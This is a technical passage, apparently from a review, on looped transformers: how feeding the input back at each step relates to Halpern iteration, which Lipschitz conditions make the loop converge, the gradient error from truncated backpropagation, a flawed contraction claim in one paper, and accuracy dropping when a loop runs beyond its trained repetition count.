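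Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums (running totals of a sequence of bits). On prefix sums, models trained on 32 bits and tested on 512 never solved the longer problems unless they received the input at every step. When all three tasks were made harder than in training, the best model that received the input at every step beat the best one that did not. Feeding the input back was not enough on its own, as adding normalisation after each loop improved the best result by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

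Pethick shows that adding the input back at each step is the same as a classical method called Halpern iteration:

z_new = βu + (1 − β) T(z).

This averages the input u with the output of a map T. If T has Lipschitz constant L, the loop's Lipschitz constant is at most (1 − β)L, so with β = ½ the loop is a contraction whenever L is below 2. It can therefore converge even if T increases the distance between some inputs.

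Existing models usually don't get this allowance, which requires the network itself to average the input with the block's output. They compute x_new = S(u + x), where S is the transformer block. To write this as Halpern iteration with β = ½, Pethick defines z = (u + x)/2 and T(z) = S(2z). The constant of T is then twice that of S, so T has a constant below 2 only if S has a constant below 1.

Averaging also means that the loop may no longer settle at a resting point of T. Suppose T leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and moves all others to the nearer end of that range. With β = ½, the loop correctly settles at 0.4 for u = 0.4. For u = 3, it settles at 2, although the nearest resting point of T is 1. Pethick removes this bias by slowly reducing β, using β = 1/log(k + 3) at step k. The loop then converges to the resting point closest to the input, provided that T has a Lipschitz constant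 of at most 1. Convergence can be very slow. For u = 3, the state is still about 1.29 after 1,000 steps.

The forgetting is also useful in training. Training a loop normally requires backpropagating through every repetition, which takes a lot of memory, so developers often backpropagate through only the last few. Pethick proves that with a fixed β, the resulting error in the gradient is at most Bq^H/(1 − q), where H is the number of repetitions included, q = (1 − β)L, and B is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect a single step. With q = ½ and H = 10, this is about 0.002B, however many repetitions came before.

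Some looped designs add a fraction of the old state, called the carry, to the block's output. *RD-ViT* (He, 2026), which presents a looped transformer that outlines structures in heart scans, describes a carry below 1 as sufficient for a contraction. But the paper's own condition is that the carry plus the block's Lipschitz constant must be below 1, so with the measured carry of about 0.36, the constant would have to be below about 0.64. The paper cites the block's boundedness, but bounded outputs do not imply a small Lipschitz constant.

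Even when a loop settles and still depends on its input, the settled state may not contain the answer. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* trained a model with eight repetitions to copy a symbol across six positions, with the input available at every step. Accuracy was 100% after eight repetitions, 89% after nine, 42% after ten, and at chance from twelve onwards, including after the state had settled. At the eighth repetition, the local spectral radius was above 1 on both inputs examined, so some small disturbances would have grown if the loop had stayed near that state. Training on repetition counts from 7 to 16 kept accuracy high within that range but not beyond it.
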